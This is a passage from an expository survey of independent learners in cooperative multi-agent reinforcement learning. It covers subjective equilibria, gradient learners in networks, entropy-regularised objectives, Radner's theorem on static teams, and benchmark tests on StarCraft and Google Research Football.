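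If all agents hold memoryless policies fixed, their naive value estimates provably converge with probability 1 under mild conditions, however little of the state the agents see. The limits are called the agents' subjective values. A joint policy is a subjective equilibrium if every agent's policy is within ε of the best according to its own subjective values.

At the end of each exploration phase in their algorithm, an agent keeps its policy if it passes this test and otherwise looks for another. If the agents see the full state, or their own local states and the exact shares, a subjective equilibrium exists, and the algorithm leads them to one with high probability. If they see less, a subjective equilibrium may not exist. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) describes the general conditions for existence as an open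 problem.

An observation can easily fail to work as a state. In one example, three agents are each in place 0, 1 or 2. Agents leave place 0 at random and otherwise go where they choose. Agent 1 always stays where it is, and agent 2 always chooses place 2. Agent 3 is in place 0 and sees that there is one agent in each place, but not which. If agent 1 is in place 1 and agent 2 is in place 2, neither will move. If their places are swapped, agent 2 is about to move to place 2. When agent 3 sees the same picture twice in a row, it can rule out the second case, so the previous observation gives it information that the latest one doesn't.

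A subjective equilibrium can be poor even compared with other equilibria. In the signalling task, for example, the memoryless sender that always sends 0 for a small bonus has no reason to change its policy, judging by its own values. The theorems for mean-field games therefore guarantee that learning settles down, but give no lower bound on the agents' rewards.

### Gradient learners in a network

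*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents connected in a network. Each agent has a local state, which changes according to its own action and its neighbours' states, and it chooses its action from that local state alone. The team maximises the undiscounted long-run average of the summed rewards. The agents learn by policy gradient. While learning, they can see the states and actions of agents up to k links away and use those agents' value estimates, so they are not independent learners in the strict sense.

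The paper opens with two counterexamples. The first has the structure of the door task. Both agents see the full state, and the team earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and 0 otherwise. If each agent starts by playing a with probability below 1/3, the team ends at 1. A single controller who set the probabilities of the four joint actions directly would not get stuck at 1, because the average reward is a linear function of those probabilities.

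The second counterexample adds a hidden state that can be L, M or R. The team earns 1 per step in L or R and nothing in M. The only agent with a choice always sees the same symbol.

| Hidden state | Next state after "left" | Next state after "right" |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | M |
| M | L | R |
| R | M | R |

If the agent plays "left" half the time, the process spends a third of its time in each state, and the average reward is 2/3. "Left" is then better than average in L and worse by the same amount in R. The agent cannot tell the two states apart, so the effects cancel and the gradient is zero. But playing "left" a quarter of the time would give an average reward of 10/13, about 0.77. So a policy with zero gradient may not even be an equilibrium.

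The counterexample is weaker as evidence of how learners behave. Playing each action with probability one half gives the agent its lowest reward, and any small deviation grows because playing either action more often raises the reward. A learner that samples its rewards would therefore drift towards always playing the same action, which earns almost 1.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove two positive results. Both assume that an agent's influence on other agents' values fades exponentially with distance in the network, and that every joint policy lets the process reach all states. In the first result, the expected squared gradient becomes small, apart from errors that depend on k and on how the agents represent their values. With shrinking step sizes, the smallest value reached in T steps falls at best slightly more slowly than T^(−1/4). A point with a small gradient could be B,B, or one like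 that in the second counterexample.

The second result is convergence to a global optimum, but of a different objective, one that gives each agent a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is ι times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when it chooses uniformly. If ι is large enough, the objective has a single peak, and the agents approach it even though each sees only its local state. The proof also requires every action to keep at least some fixed probability throughout.

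In the door task, the objective becomes concave, and so has a single peak, once the bonus ι exceeds 0.375. At the peak for ι = 0.4, each agent plays A with probability 0.84, and the door opens on 65 per cent of attempts, only slightly more often than at B,B. A bonus of 0.25 is enough to remove the trap at B,B, and the door then opens on 84 per cent of attempts, but the theorem does not cover a bonus that weak.

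The agents could reduce the bonus gradually to recover the lost reward. In the door task, this takes the team from its peak to A,A. In the 3×3 game with penalties of −12, a large bonus makes both agents choose actions almost uniformly at random, which makes action 1 the worst choice for each. As the bonus shrinks, they stop choosing action 1 and end with a reward of 0 instead of 8.

### When an equilibrium has to be optimal

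Radner proved in 1962 that in one class of partially observed teams, every equilibrium, meaning a joint policy that no agent can improve alone, is optimal. The result covers static teams, in which each agent acts once and no agent's action affects what another observes. The proof assumes that the actions are real numbers, that for every state of the world the team's reward is a concave and differentiable function of all the actions together, and that some mild technical conditions hold.

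The proof is short. Let agent i choose uᵢ after observing yᵢ, and let R be the reward. At an equilibrium, agent i can't gain by changing its action after any observation, so the average of ∂R/∂uᵢ given yᵢ is zero. Now replace the equilibrium actions u by those of any other joint policy, u′. Because R is concave,

R(u′) ≤ R(u) + Σ (∂R/∂uᵢ)(u′ᵢ − uᵢ).

The difference u′ᵢ − uᵢ depends only on yᵢ, and the average of ∂R/∂uᵢ given yᵢ is zero, so every term in the sum averages to zero. The other joint policy therefore earns no more on average.

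For example, two agents want their actions to add up to an unknown number x, and the reward is −(u₁ + u₂ − x)². Each agent observes x plus noise, where x and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If agent 2 multiplies its observation by k, agent 1's best reply is to multiply its own by (1 − k)/2. If the agents take turns replying, starting from k = 0, their factors are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, converging to 1/3. By Radner's theorem, no other pair of rules, linear or not, gives a higher expected reward.

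The door task breaks the concavity condition. If the agents randomise, the policy halfway between A,A and B,B has each agent playing A half the time. The door then opens 37.5 per cent of the time, but a concave reward would require at least 75 per cent, the average of 90 and 60. The signalling task also breaks the static condition, because the second agent observes the first agent's action. The theorem therefore covers few of the problems people use reinforcement learning for, but it does not require the agents to see the state.

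### Sharing observations

Agents can also avoid some of the difficulty by telling each other what they see. The risk-seeking planning paper describes a method based on common information, which is what all the agents know. The method replaces the team with an imaginary coordinator that sees only this information and gives each agent a rule for turning its private observations into an action. The coordinator faces a one-agent problem, and every agent can run the coordinator's calculation because it has the same information. In the signalling task, the coordinator would tell the sender to copy the bit, and would then know what the signal means.

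The number of rules limits this approach. If an agent has two possible observations and two actions and hasn't shared its last K observations, the coordinator can choose from 2^(2ᴷ) rules for it. That is 4 rules for K = 1, 256 for K = 3 and 4.3 billion for K = 5. Bernstein and colleagues describe an early algorithm with the same doubly exponential growth for agents that share information every K steps. They also mention a tractable algorithm for agents that share at every step with a one-step delay.

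Not every agent needs information from every other agent. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out which agents' states and actions a learner needs to estimate its own values exactly, given which agents affect each agent's state, observations and reward. In one of their examples, each agent controls the temperature of one zone of a building, and heat passes through shared walls. Over one step, a zone's temperature depends only on its neighbours, but over a long enough period it depends on every zone connected to it. They therefore also test a version that ignores distant agents, and it learned faster than the exact one when there were many agents. They do not prove convergence.

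### Scores on robots, StarCraft and football

Jiang and Lu tested best possible Q-learning in settings their theorem does not cover. Besides the simulated robots, they used battles in the video game StarCraft with two to nine agents, and two exercises with three and four agents from Google Research Football, a simulated football game. Each agent saw only part of the state in these tests. Their method generally did better than plain independent learners, hysteretic learners, I2Q and MA2QL. Its advantage over I2Q was clearer in football than in StarCraft, which they attribute to football's greater randomness.

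The version they tested differs from the one in the theorem. On the robots they set λ to 0.5, halfway between the theorem's update and plain independent Q-learning. In one of these tasks, any λ between 0.2 and 0.8 gave an improvement. They also limited the partially observed robot tests to two agents, because with more agents each one saw too little to support a strong policy. The method did well on a robot with 17 agents, but in that test every agent saw the full state.

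When a learning curve levels off, the team's reward has stopped changing, but the policies may still be changing. The team may be at an optimum, at a poor equilibrium or at a point that is not an equilibrium. To test for an equilibrium, a researcher could freeze all agents but one, train that one further and measure any gain in reward. A gain would prove that the team was not at an equilibrium, but no gain might only mean that the training was too weak.

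To test whether a policy is optimal, a researcher needs to know an upper limit on the reward. A win rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a team that wins nearly every battle must be close to the best possible win rate. No one knows the limit for the robots. The test also needs enough runs, because with four random seeds per task, even four successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 40 per cent.

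Testing independent learners on small Dec-POMDPs would give a clearer answer. Planners that know the model have found nearly optimal policies for several standard problems of this kind, and the risk-seeking method was tested against them. Independent learners could run on the same problems, where their distance from the optimum can be calculated.
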